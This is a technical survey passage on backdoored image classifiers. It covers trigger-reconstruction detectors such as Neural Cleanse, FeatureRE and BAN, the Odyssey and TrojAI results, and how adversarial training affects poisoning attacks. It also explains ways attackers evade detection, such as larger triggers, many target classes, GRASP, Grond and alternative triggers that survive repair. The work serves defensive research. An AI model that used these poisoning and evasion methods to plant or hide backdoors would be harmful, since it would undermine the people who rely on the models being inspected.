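Suppose the masks for a ten-class network have sizes 30, 82, 88, 92, 95, 98, 100, 103, 107 and 112. The median is 96.5 and the MAD is 7.5, so the first class has an index of 66.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 6. No other class has an index above 1.4. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would give the first class a score of only 2.6, because the small mask increases the standard deviation.

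The threshold of 2 is fairly low for a test applied to many classes. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would be small enough to be flagged by chance. A clean ten-class network would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. In one backdoored network that recognised 1,283 people's faces, the test also flagged 23 classes that were not the target.

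The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always look like the originals. For the four networks with poisoned training data, they appeared in the right place and were somewhat smaller. The digit network's trigger had 16 pixels, for example, and the reconstruction had a mask size of 12. For the other two networks, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the reconstructions appeared in a different part of the image, and one had a mask only 9% as large as the original. A reconstruction can therefore reveal the target class even if it doesn't match the attacker's trigger.

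### When the mask is not small

The test relies on the target class having a much smaller mask than the others. An attacker can avoid this in several ways, such as using a larger trigger. On German traffic signs, the target class stopped standing out when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was higher for the face network, where the test found triggers covering up to 39% of the image because clean classes needed larger masks.

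Another way to evade outlier detection is to plant backdoors for many target classes, so that small masks are no longer unusual. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, the outlier index became unreliable, although the search still reconstructed every trigger correctly. If several triggers lead to the same class, one run of the search finds only one of them.

A trigger might also work only on images of one source class. A search over images from all classes would probably miss it, so the inspector has to search every pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43. Even with only one search per target class, the test took 5.2 hours on the face network. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early.

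Colour filters and warps pose a more basic problem. They change nearly every pixel, so no small mask can describe them, even when their effect inside the network is simple.

### Reconstruction in activation space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, applied the mask to the activations instead of the pixels. They examined networks with six kinds of backdoor, including ones triggered by an image filter or a warp. In each, a small group of late-layer units took on similar values for most triggered images, whatever the images showed. Fixing those units at those values and leaving the rest free to vary should therefore produce the target class.

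The difficulty is that a search over activations could choose values that no realistic image would produce. Their method, FeatureRE, therefore also trains a small network F to alter the images, and takes the values from the altered images:

> minimise over F and m: loss of B[(1 − m) × a + m × t], with the suspected target as the label

Here a stands for the activations of clean images at the last convolutional layer, t is the average of the altered images' activations on the masked units, and B is the rest of the classifier. The search requires that the altered images look similar to the originals, that their masked activations vary little from image to image, and that the mask stay small. FeatureRE flags a class if the replacement sends more than 80% of images to that class. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% across four image sets and seven attacks.

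*UNICORN*, a 2023 follow-up by Wang, Mei and colleagues, extended the search to triggers in other spaces. According to Reese and colleagues, it learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. It can therefore look for a trigger that is simple in, say, the image's frequencies but complicated in its pixels. A third detector, BTI-DBF, first separates the activations that the network needs for correct answers from the rest. It then trains a generator to produce triggers that mainly change the other activations, so it doesn't need a separate search for every class.

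All these methods need some clean images. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that needs none, based on the observation that certain units in backdoored networks have unusually high activations. The method starts from random inputs and searches for a change that maximizes activations, while learning which units matter most. It then scores each class, and the target class's score is an outlier.

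### Adding noise to the weights

Methods that search activations can miss simple patch triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that patches changed late activations less distinctively than warps and other advanced triggers did. BTI-DBF detected only 5 of their 20 ResNet18 networks with patch backdoors. Its mask tended to grow until it covered nearly all the activations, leaving almost none assigned to the backdoor. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised the number of networks detected to 18.

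BAN changes the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small, and uses PGD to find the values that most increase the loss on clean images. In a clean network, this should spread the errors over many classes. In a backdoored network, the easiest way to cause errors is often to activate the backdoor, so the errors collect in the target class.

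Suppose a neuron that detects the trigger receives a weighted input of 2.0 from an ordinary image and has a bias of −2.1. The total is −0.1, so the neuron's ReLU outputs 0. Increasing the weights by 10% and shrinking the bias by 10% changes the total to 2.2 − 1.89 = 0.31. If the neuron's connection to the target class has a weight of 20, that class's score rises by 6.2 even though the image contains no trigger.

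The results varied with the random starting point, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a small mask m that keeps the activations needed for correct answers:

> minimise over m: (loss using m × activations) − (loss using (1 − m) × activations) + λ × (size of m)

BAN then runs the noisy network using only the other activations, 1 − m, and flags the network as backdoored if the errors concentrate in one class. This step barely affected accuracy in clean networks but sharply reduced it in backdoored ones.

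Xu and colleagues compared BAN with earlier detectors on CIFAR-10, using 60 networks for each kind of backdoor and 60 clean ones. The table shows how many networks in each group of 60 each detector flagged as backdoored. The version of BTI-DBF tested includes the added size penalty.

| Detector | Patch | Faint overlay | Slight warp (WaNet) | Pattern that varies by image | Reduced colours | Clean | Correct overall |
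|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 60.6% |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 | 72.5% |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 | 78.6% |
| BTI-DBF | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 | 86.4% |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 | 97.2% |

Neural Cleanse did very well on the triggers it was designed for and never flagged a clean network. The activation-space methods covered more kinds of trigger but had more false alarms. BAN took 56 seconds for a ResNet18 network, compared with 298 for FeatureRE.

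### Weak backdoors and easily recognised classes

A detector that looks for one class that stands out can wrongly flag a clean class that is easy to reach because its features are very distinctive. It can also miss a weak backdoor whose target class is no easier to reach than such clean classes. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address both problems by removing each class's ordinary features from the search.

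They explain the idea with a linear classifier. A clean class's row of weights, w_k, is a combination of that class's training images. The target class's row also includes a contribution from triggered images. A simple detector would find the highest score that any input y of length 1 can get for each class. Their version adds a restriction:

> score for class k = largest w_k · y, where y has length 1 and is at right angles to every clean image of class k

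This makes the score exactly 0 for a clean class. For the target class, the score is the length of the part of w_k that comes from the trigger and not from the class's own images.

Suppose a clean class has weights (5, 0) and the target class has weights (3, 2), where the first number comes from each class's own images and the second from the trigger. Without the restriction, the scores are 5 and √13 (about 3.6), so the clean class looks more suspicious. With the restriction, the scores are 0 and 2, so the target class looks more suspicious.

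Deep networks don't separate as neatly, so the method uses about ten clean images per class to learn which late activations each class normally relies on. It then penalises the search when its activations point in a similar direction. Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several detectors, including MMBD, which looks for any input that gives a class the largest possible lead over the next class.

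They tested these detectors on backdoors with close to the lowest poisoning rate that still worked. On CIFAR-10, a small patch reached an attack success rate of 99.9% with only 0.1% of the training images, or 50 images, poisoned. UNICORN detected 54% of these backdoors, compared with a published figure of 95% at a 5% poisoning rate. BTI-DBF fell from 100% to 72%. Each percentage in the table is out of 50 trials, with five runs on each of ten networks. A detection counts only if the detector also names the right target class.

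| Detector | Patch backdoors detected | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 54% | 48% |
| BTI-DBF | 72% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF, stricter threshold | 12% | 60% |
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse with the penalty | 100% | 30% |
| MMBD | 82% | 14% |
| MMBD with the penalty | 92% | 4% |

The false alarms make the drops look even worse. BTI-DBF flagged every clean network, so its 72% measures only how often it named the right class. However, Neural Cleanse, an older detector, still caught 90% of the patches at a low poisoning rate. The earlier figures for UNICORN and BTI-DBF come from other researchers' experiments, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop.

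The new penalty helps less when the attacker makes the backdoor more selective. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that affects only one source class. They put the trigger on images of other classes without changing their labels, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger there. MMBD with the penalty detected 96% of ordinary one-source patch backdoors but only 70% of the selective ones.

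### One perturbation for many images

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the network is undecided between two classes. Here, an image's margin is its straight-line distance to the nearest boundary. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) examined whether backdoors change margins and the directions of the shortest paths to the boundary.

For a linear classifier with two classes and score w · x + b, the margin, or distance from an input x to the decision boundary, is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, and the shortest path to the boundary runs along w. For a deep network, one can estimate the margin by approximating the classifier as linear around the image, moving to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating both steps until the predicted class changes.

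They measured average margins in clean networks and in three groups of backdoored ones. In the first group, the trigger sends every class to a single target. In the second, it sends each class to a different target. The third mixes the two.

| Networks | Clean | Single target | Different targets | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI practice round | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| Handwritten digits | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
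| Pictures of clothing | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |

Single-target backdoors reduced the average margin every time. The other two kinds reduced it for digits but raised it for CIFAR-10 and, slightly, for clothing. Edraki and colleagues suggest that where the margin rose, the triggered images act as a regulariser, a mild constraint that smooths the boundary. The changes on CIFAR-10 are small in either direction, so the margin alone would be a poor test.

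The directions of the shortest paths can also help reveal a backdoor. In a clean network, different images tend to need different changes to cross a boundary, but in backdoored networks the shortest paths were more closely aligned with a few shared directions, regardless of the type of backdoor.

The detector uses this alignment to build one perturbation for all images:

1. Take a small batch of clean images, such as 40 per class, and start with a shared perturbation r of zero.
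2. Add r to every image and find the direction of each image's shortest path to a boundary.
3. Scale each direction to length 1, add them all to r and rescale r to a fixed length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies more than half of the batch, or for at most ten rounds.
5. Add r to the remaining images. Flag the network if it misclassifies at least half of them.

Aligned directions reinforce each other in step 3, while others cancel out. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to a vector of length 2.6, while three directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero.

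Odyssey's detector correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 66.8% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse looks for a single class that all images can easily reach, so it isn't well suited to backdoors with several targets. The Odyssey detector's accuracy was lower on networks that classify digits (86.4%) or clothing (85.3%) and on the three sets of standard TrojAI networks (73% to 85%).

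A larger margin did not always hide the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.4% of the backdoors with different targets and 97.8% of the mixed ones, although both groups had larger margins than clean networks. On clothing images, it caught 74.7% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 81.6% of single-target backdoors. It also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean networks trained on digits.

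### Reconstruction in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably TrojAI's most successful approach and report acceptable results with it in more than half of the rounds. In the first four image-classification rounds they list, the Purdue team's reconstruction methods had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92. Another team's methods scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so the details of the search matter a lot.

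Much of the teams' work aimed to make the search faster and more selective. One Purdue method, K-Arm, keeps switching to whichever class looks most promising, based on how small that class's trigger is and how quickly the trigger is shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with searching every class in full. SRI's TopoTrigger favours patches made of a few connected pieces, produces several different candidates, and uses a trained classifier to assess them.

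Speed mattered even more for object detectors, which find and label many objects in one picture. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrows the search to likely pairs of classes and likely parts of the picture, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It was the best backdoor detector in round 13, where linear weight analysis failed.

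The scores only partly support the judgement. In a later image-classification round, linear weight analysis scored 0.99 and the listed reconstruction method scored 0.86. The reconstruction chapter also includes a near-perfect detector for reinforcement learning that compares gradients without explicitly reconstructing a trigger.

Attackers can also target the search for the trigger. GRASP, for example, changes how the network responds to inputs close to the triggered ones, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. Reese and colleagues say that reconstruction also generally assumes a consistent trigger that is small, at least in its effect on the activations.

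### Why adversarial training affects these tests

All these methods measure how easily inputs can be pushed into the wrong class. A backdoor makes this easier by adding a shortcut to the target class. Neural Cleanse measures how large a patch is needed, and FeatureRE checks whether a limited change to the image and a few activations is enough. BAN perturbs the weights, MMBD searches for the largest lead one class can have over the others, and Odyssey applies one perturbation to many images.

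Adversarial training changes the same property by making it harder for small changes to the input to cause an error. In the linear example, an inspector could separate the two standard classifiers by flagging any classifier whose estimated distance to an error is below 0.16. The robust backdoored classifier would pass this test because its distance is 0.33, even though its backdoor works.

Neural Cleanse compares classes within one network, but adversarial training could still hide a backdoor from it by making the clean classes' mask sizes vary more. In the earlier example, making all ten masks 50% larger would leave the first class's index at about 6, and enlarging only the nine clean masks would raise it to 6.9. But tripling those nine masks' distances from the median, while leaving the first mask unchanged, would lower the index to 1.99, just below the threshold.

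It is hard to predict which of these is most likely. Adversarial training usually limits how much each pixel can change, while Neural Cleanse makes large changes to a few pixels, so a network that resists one may not resist the other. Adversarial training could even help an inspector by reducing the trigger-like patterns that are common in clean networks trained without it. However, Odyssey was least accurate on adversarially trained networks.

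## Networks that are both adversarially trained and backdoored

A developer may unknowingly run adversarial training on data that an attacker has already poisoned. The two training objectives then combine:

> **Adversarial training on poisoned data:** minimise over θ: Σ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the clean examples + Σ max L(θ, x + Δ + δ, t) over the poisoned ones, with every δ inside the budget

The network must assign the true label to slightly altered clean images and the attacker's label to slightly altered triggered ones. The linear example could do both because its trigger was much larger than the perturbation budget. In deep networks, researchers have measured attack success rates from almost 0% to 100% after this kind of training.

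Part of the variation comes from how the attacker labels the poisoned images. A dirty-label attack stamps the trigger on images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. A clean-label attack stamps it only on images that already belong to the target class, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Clean-label backdoors are usually harder to plant, because the network can learn the right label from the rest of the image and ignore the trigger.

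### A clean-label attack that works better on robust networks

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) used a deliberately weak clean-label attack. They stamped a small patch in the bottom-right corner of about half of the target class's training images. The patch was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 21 × 21 on ImageNet's larger photographs. Half a class is 5% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but 0.05% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

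They then trained two networks on the same poisoned data, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for digits (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 8 for the other datasets (on a scale from 0 to 255).

| Image set | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
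| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attack that almost always failed on the standard ImageNet network worked about two thirds of the time on the robust one. Adversarial training also raised the success rate when Weng and colleagues made the trigger smaller, rarer or less regular. Each cell below gives the success rate after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

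| Version of the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest patch (one pixel, or 7 × 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| About a tenth of the target class poisoned | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark instead of a patch | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
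| Blue removed from a small area | – | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

In further tests, Weng and colleagues saw the same increase when they trained with one-step attacks, used an ℓ2 budget, or doubled the number of filters in each layer. The increase was smallest for one-step training on ImageNet, where success rose from 3.9% to 18.8%.

Interval bound propagation is a training method that calculates a guaranteed limit on how far any change within the budget can move the network's scores. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised attack success from 81.8% to 100%, but it also cut accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

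A reviewer asked whether a penalty on large input gradients would have a similar effect. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10:

| Strength of the penalty | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 13.2% |
| Attack success | 45.3% | 80.2% | 88.9% | 99.3% |

Attack success rose with robustness, but mostly before the network was noticeably robust. This suggests that the choice of features matters more than the network's final robustness.

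### Why robust networks rely more on the trigger

Weng and colleagues explain the increase by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. A trigger that is larger than the budget and always comes with the same label is a robust feature, so adversarial training keeps it while removing many competing features. Their plots of input gradients fit this explanation, since the robust ImageNet network's gradients followed the visible parts of objects more closely than the standard network's.

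They describe the blue-channel trigger as an exception because people would not see it as a high-level feature. It may not be an exception under the formal definition, because removing all the blue from a bright pixel changes that pixel by far more than 8.

The final layer's update rule probably also contributes, since an image changes its class's weights less when the network already gives that class a high probability. Suppose a standard network gives a stamped image of a bird a 98% chance of being a bird, and a robust network gives it 60%. The factor (1 − p) in the update is then 0.02 in the standard network and 0.40 in the robust one, so the robust network's weights change much more in response to features that help predict "bird", including the trigger.

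NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the reviewers questioned whether "trade-off" was the right word. In the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), they suggested the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label.

Other results support the narrower claim. The researchers told the reviewers that a dirty-label attack had similar success with either kind of training. Even a standard network must rely on the trigger to fit the false labels, so adversarial training adds little. Backdoor success and adversarial robustness also do not always rise together. Weng and colleagues tested networks with added layers that smooth out noise in the activations. On CIFAR-10, such a network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy under adversarial attack, yet the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. On MNIST, a network with the same kind of layers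 and adversarial training had 90.6% accuracy under adversarial attack, and the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time.

### Filtering poisoned data with a robust network

Weng and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on the target class and measured what share of the images that each method removed were poisoned. The table shows the results for clean-label poison and adversarially trained networks.

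| Share of the target class poisoned | Spectral signatures, CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures, ImageNet | Activation clustering, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 3.7% |

These figures are close to what a defender would get by removing images from the target class at random. After filtering and retraining at the highest poisoning level, the CIFAR-10 backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time. Activation clustering reduced the ImageNet backdoor's success from 65.4% to 11.9%, but Weng and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing so many genuine images that the network recognised only 8% of the target class, down from 38%.

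These failures can't be attributed to robustness alone, because the comparison networks differed in both training method and poison type. They had ordinary training and dirty-label poison. A clean-label image belongs to the target class, so its activations should resemble that class's even in a standard network. Testing clean-label poison with ordinary training, and dirty-label poison with adversarial training, would show how much each change contributed. Spectral signatures also worked poorly in the comparison group. On CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the images it removed were poisoned, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 100% to 98.9%.

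Neural Cleanse worked better on the robust networks. Weng and colleagues used it to reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tuned the network until the reconstruction no longer predicted any class. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this repair cut attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% in the standard network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the robust one. The reconstructed watermark also looked more like the original in the robust network. The label type again differed between the two groups, but this is some evidence that adversarial training can make a trigger easier to reconstruct.

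### Changing the type of perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the earlier experiments covered too few kinds of adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation types and budgets.

Their first attack, a clean-label one, put a 3 × 3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images, or 5% of the target class. With ℓ∞ training, attack success increased with the perturbation budget and was still 100% at 12/255, much as in the earlier study. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

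Spatial adversarial training worked much better against this patch. It lets the inner attack move pixels short distances instead of changing their values. With a small spatial budget, attack success was close to zero and accuracy was about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels breaks up the patch, so the network stops using it as a reliable sign of the target class. Random movements were less effective. With both methods at about 84% accuracy, the patch worked 3% of the time after training with adversarial movements and 45% after training with random ones.

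The results were reversed for a dirty-label attack that blended a faint cartoon over the whole image. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of only 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Both kinds of training stopped WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger.

A calculation helps explain the difference between patches and overlays. If a patch changes nine pixels by 200 units each, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 units can undo at most 4% of the change. The same attacker can undo up to 80% of a faint overlay that changes every pixel by 10 units. Moving pixels a short distance scrambles the small patch but probably leaves much of a large, smooth overlay recognisable.

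Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, and average accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. They also designed an attack specifically against adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. But it never succeeded more than 49% of the time even against ordinary training, so a stronger attacker might do better.

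In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate. Spatial training defended against most dirty-label patches but not at a rate of 10%, and the combined training only partly suppressed the patch at 5% and 10%. In two-dimensional plots of the networks' activations, poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary training but not after the combined training. The combined training had largely prevented these backdoors from forming, so the plots don't show that adversarial training hides working backdoors from activation clustering.

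### Triggers within the budget

If a dirty-label trigger fits inside the budget, the training examples contradict each other. Suppose an attacker copies an image of a seven, adds a trigger that changes no pixel by more than 0.3 and labels the copy "0". With a budget of 0.3, adversarial training requires the network to answer "0" for every image within 0.3 of the copy, including the original, and "7" for every image within 0.3 of the original, including the copy. No network can do both, and the conflict exists for any trigger up to twice the budget, because the image halfway between the original and the copy is within the budget of both.

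In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) use this kind of conflict to test the training data. They assume that the trigger comes from a known set of changes that never alter an image's true class, and that the learner can minimise the worst-case loss over that set. With enough data, a low worst-case training loss then means that the network also resists the trigger, while a high one gives the developer a reason to reject the data.

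Deep networks don't clearly meet these assumptions, so Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST. They added dirty-label images with a faint X in the top left corner, which changed pixels by at most 0.3, and used the same limit for perturbations in PGD training. The table gives the results for target class 0.

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
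| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, PGD training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, PGD training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Training error under attack, PGD training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Error on clean test images, PGD training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The results were similar for the other nine target classes, where the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time. Under PGD training, the training error stayed about two or three percentage points above the percentage of training data that was poisoned, which suggests that the network learned almost none of the false labels. The developer could notice this error and inspect the data, but a buyer of the finished network would not see it, because the error on clean test images was low.

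### What decides whether the backdoor survives

| Experiment | Trigger and labels | Share of data poisoned | Adversarial training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, true labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, true labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, true labels | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 100% |
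| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, true labels | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Almost 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, true labels | 0.5% | Spatial | Almost 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint overlay, false labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint X, false labels | 5–30% | ℓ∞, 0.3 | At most 6% |

Differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement. A patch that replaces pixels can survive ℓ∞ adversarial training because it changes them by far more than the perturbation budget allows. Poisoned images that keep their true labels also avoid the contradiction that made the faint X fail. Training with perturbations that damage the trigger, such as moving a patch's pixels, can prevent the network from learning it.

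The two results at 16/255 differ even though the trigger type and the labels are the same. The main difference between the attacks is that one poisoned half of the target class and the other only 5%. The rule for robust linear classifiers suggests why this matters. These classifiers keep a feature only if its average is large compared with the budget. A trigger that changes a pixel by the full range of 1 shifts that pixel's average by 0.5 if it appears in half of the class, but by only 0.05 if it appears in 5%. A budget of 16/255 is about 0.063, which is between these two shifts.

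This is only a rough guide because the groups used different networks and patches, and a deep network can respond to a whole pattern instead of average pixel values. On MNIST, a trigger in about a tenth of the target class's images still worked 52.6% of the time, even though it could shift the average pixel value by at most 0.1, below the perturbation budget of 0.3.

A newer attack, Grond, is another reason not to rely on trigger size. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three kinds of CIFAR-10 network much more resistant to PGD but did not lower Grond's success rate, even though Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation.

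### Removing a backdoor after training

Adversarial training may be more useful for repairing a network that already has a backdoor. Niu, Sun and colleagues start with a finished network and a small set of extra images (*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, 2024). In the simplest version, where the extra images are clean, they create adversarial examples for the backdoored network, then fine-tune it first on these examples with their true labels and then on the unaltered images to recover accuracy. The extra images don't reinforce the trigger, unlike the poisoned data in the earlier experiments.

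They expected this to work because a backdoor changes which classes a network mistakes adversarial examples for. When they attacked a backdoored CIFAR-10 network without aiming at any particular class, it classified more than 40% of the altered images as the backdoor's target class. In a clean network, the errors were spread almost evenly across classes. The altered images also produced late-layer activations similar to those of triggered images, so training on them with their true labels should weaken the trigger's link to the target class.

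They support this with a theorem for a linear classifier. Let ℓ be the number of poisoned images, |P| the length of the trigger, K the number of classes and τ the margin on clean training images. If A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2K/(e^τ + K), then under their assumptions

> share of the adversarial change that lies along the trigger ≥ 0.41A / √((0.41A)² + (A + B)²)

However large A becomes, this guarantee never exceeds 38%, so the two directions could still be about 67 degrees apart. A share of 38% is far more than chance would give in a CIFAR-10 image, where a random direction would typically have a share of about 2%. But Niu and colleagues describe the two directions as very similar, which is a stronger claim than this guarantee supports.

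Abad and colleagues found the opposite. When they ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class was among the least common wrong answers. For one WaNet backdoor, the network assigned only 1% of the altered images to that class. They suggest that PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and that the region the backdoor uses is usually farther away. It is unclear why the results disagree, so an inspector can't yet rely on the distribution of PGD errors to detect a backdoor.

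They also looked at what remains after a defender removes a known trigger. They used the direction d in which the original trigger moves late activations φ(x), and searched for a new change to each image that would

> maximise: −L(θ, x, t) + β × (φ(x) · d)

The first term favours the target class, and the second favours moving the activations the way the original trigger did. They call the results alternative triggers. The table shows how often the original and alternative triggers worked after each of two repairs to CIFAR-10 networks. One repair fine-tunes the network while adding BAN's noise to its weights. The other, neural attention distillation (NAD), trains the network to imitate a clean network's internal responses.

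| Original backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers with true labels did not reliably help either. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the same triggers still worked on 97.7% of CIFAR-10 images afterwards.

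A defender therefore shouldn't declare a network safe just because the known trigger has stopped working. However, the remaining weakness may not all come from the backdoor. The search for alternative triggers makes a separate change for each image, and such changes also easily push standard clean networks into a chosen class. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks, but they don't report running the search on them. Repeating the search on both clean and backdoored robust networks would be more informative, because ordinary adversarial changes succeed less often on robust networks.

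### What robustness reveals about a backdoor

A PGD test gives very little evidence about whether a network has a backdoor. Weng and colleagues found that a network's robustness hardly changed when they varied the trigger, even though the backdoor's success rate varied widely.

Knowing how the developer trained the network is more useful because it suggests which triggers to look for. After ℓ∞ training, a faint dirty-label overlay is less likely to have survived than a patch, so an inspector with limited time should start with patches. After spatial training, overlays deserve more attention. Finding a patch that works doesn't prove that someone implanted a backdoor, since *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clean adversarially trained ImageNet networks can also have trigger-like weaknesses.

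## Detector tests on adversarially trained models

Round 3 of the TrojAI programme tested whether detectors could find backdoors in adversarially trained networks. In *image-classification-dec2020*, the US standards agency NIST describes 1,008 image classifiers from the round, half of them backdoored. Each recognises between 5 and 25 invented traffic signs on road backgrounds with over 99% accuracy. The unseen test set had another 288 models from the same source.

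Round 3 used the same design as Round 2 but added adversarial training. Kulp-McDowall (2020) told the teams in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the organisers varied the training settings to see how they affect the detectability of backdoors. The organisers also moved on from Round 2 because they worried about false positives in its data.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PGD, or a faster method with a single attack step |
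| Perturbation budget | 4, 8 or 16 out of 255 |
| Share of batches attacked | 10% or 30% |
| Steps per PGD attack | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |

The PGD step size was twice the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, so the steps together could move a pixel across the whole allowed range.

A batch is the group of images that a network processes before each weight update. If the attack applies to a share r of the batches, the training objective is

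> minimise over θ: (1 − r) × average of L(θ, x, y) + r × average of [max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Standard min-max adversarial training attacks every batch (r = 1), so Round 3's version is much milder. In the linear example, each unit of weight on a weak input adds 0.1 to the margin, and an attack subtracts 0.2. If the loss falls in proportion to the margin, the average gain is 0.1 − 0.2r, which is positive at r = 0.3. The classifier would keep using its weak inputs unless more than half of the batches were attacked. Real loss functions give more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, so attacked batches probably matter more than they do in this example. Even so, the Round 3 models may not be very robust, and NIST's description doesn't include their accuracy under attack.

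### Odyssey's detector

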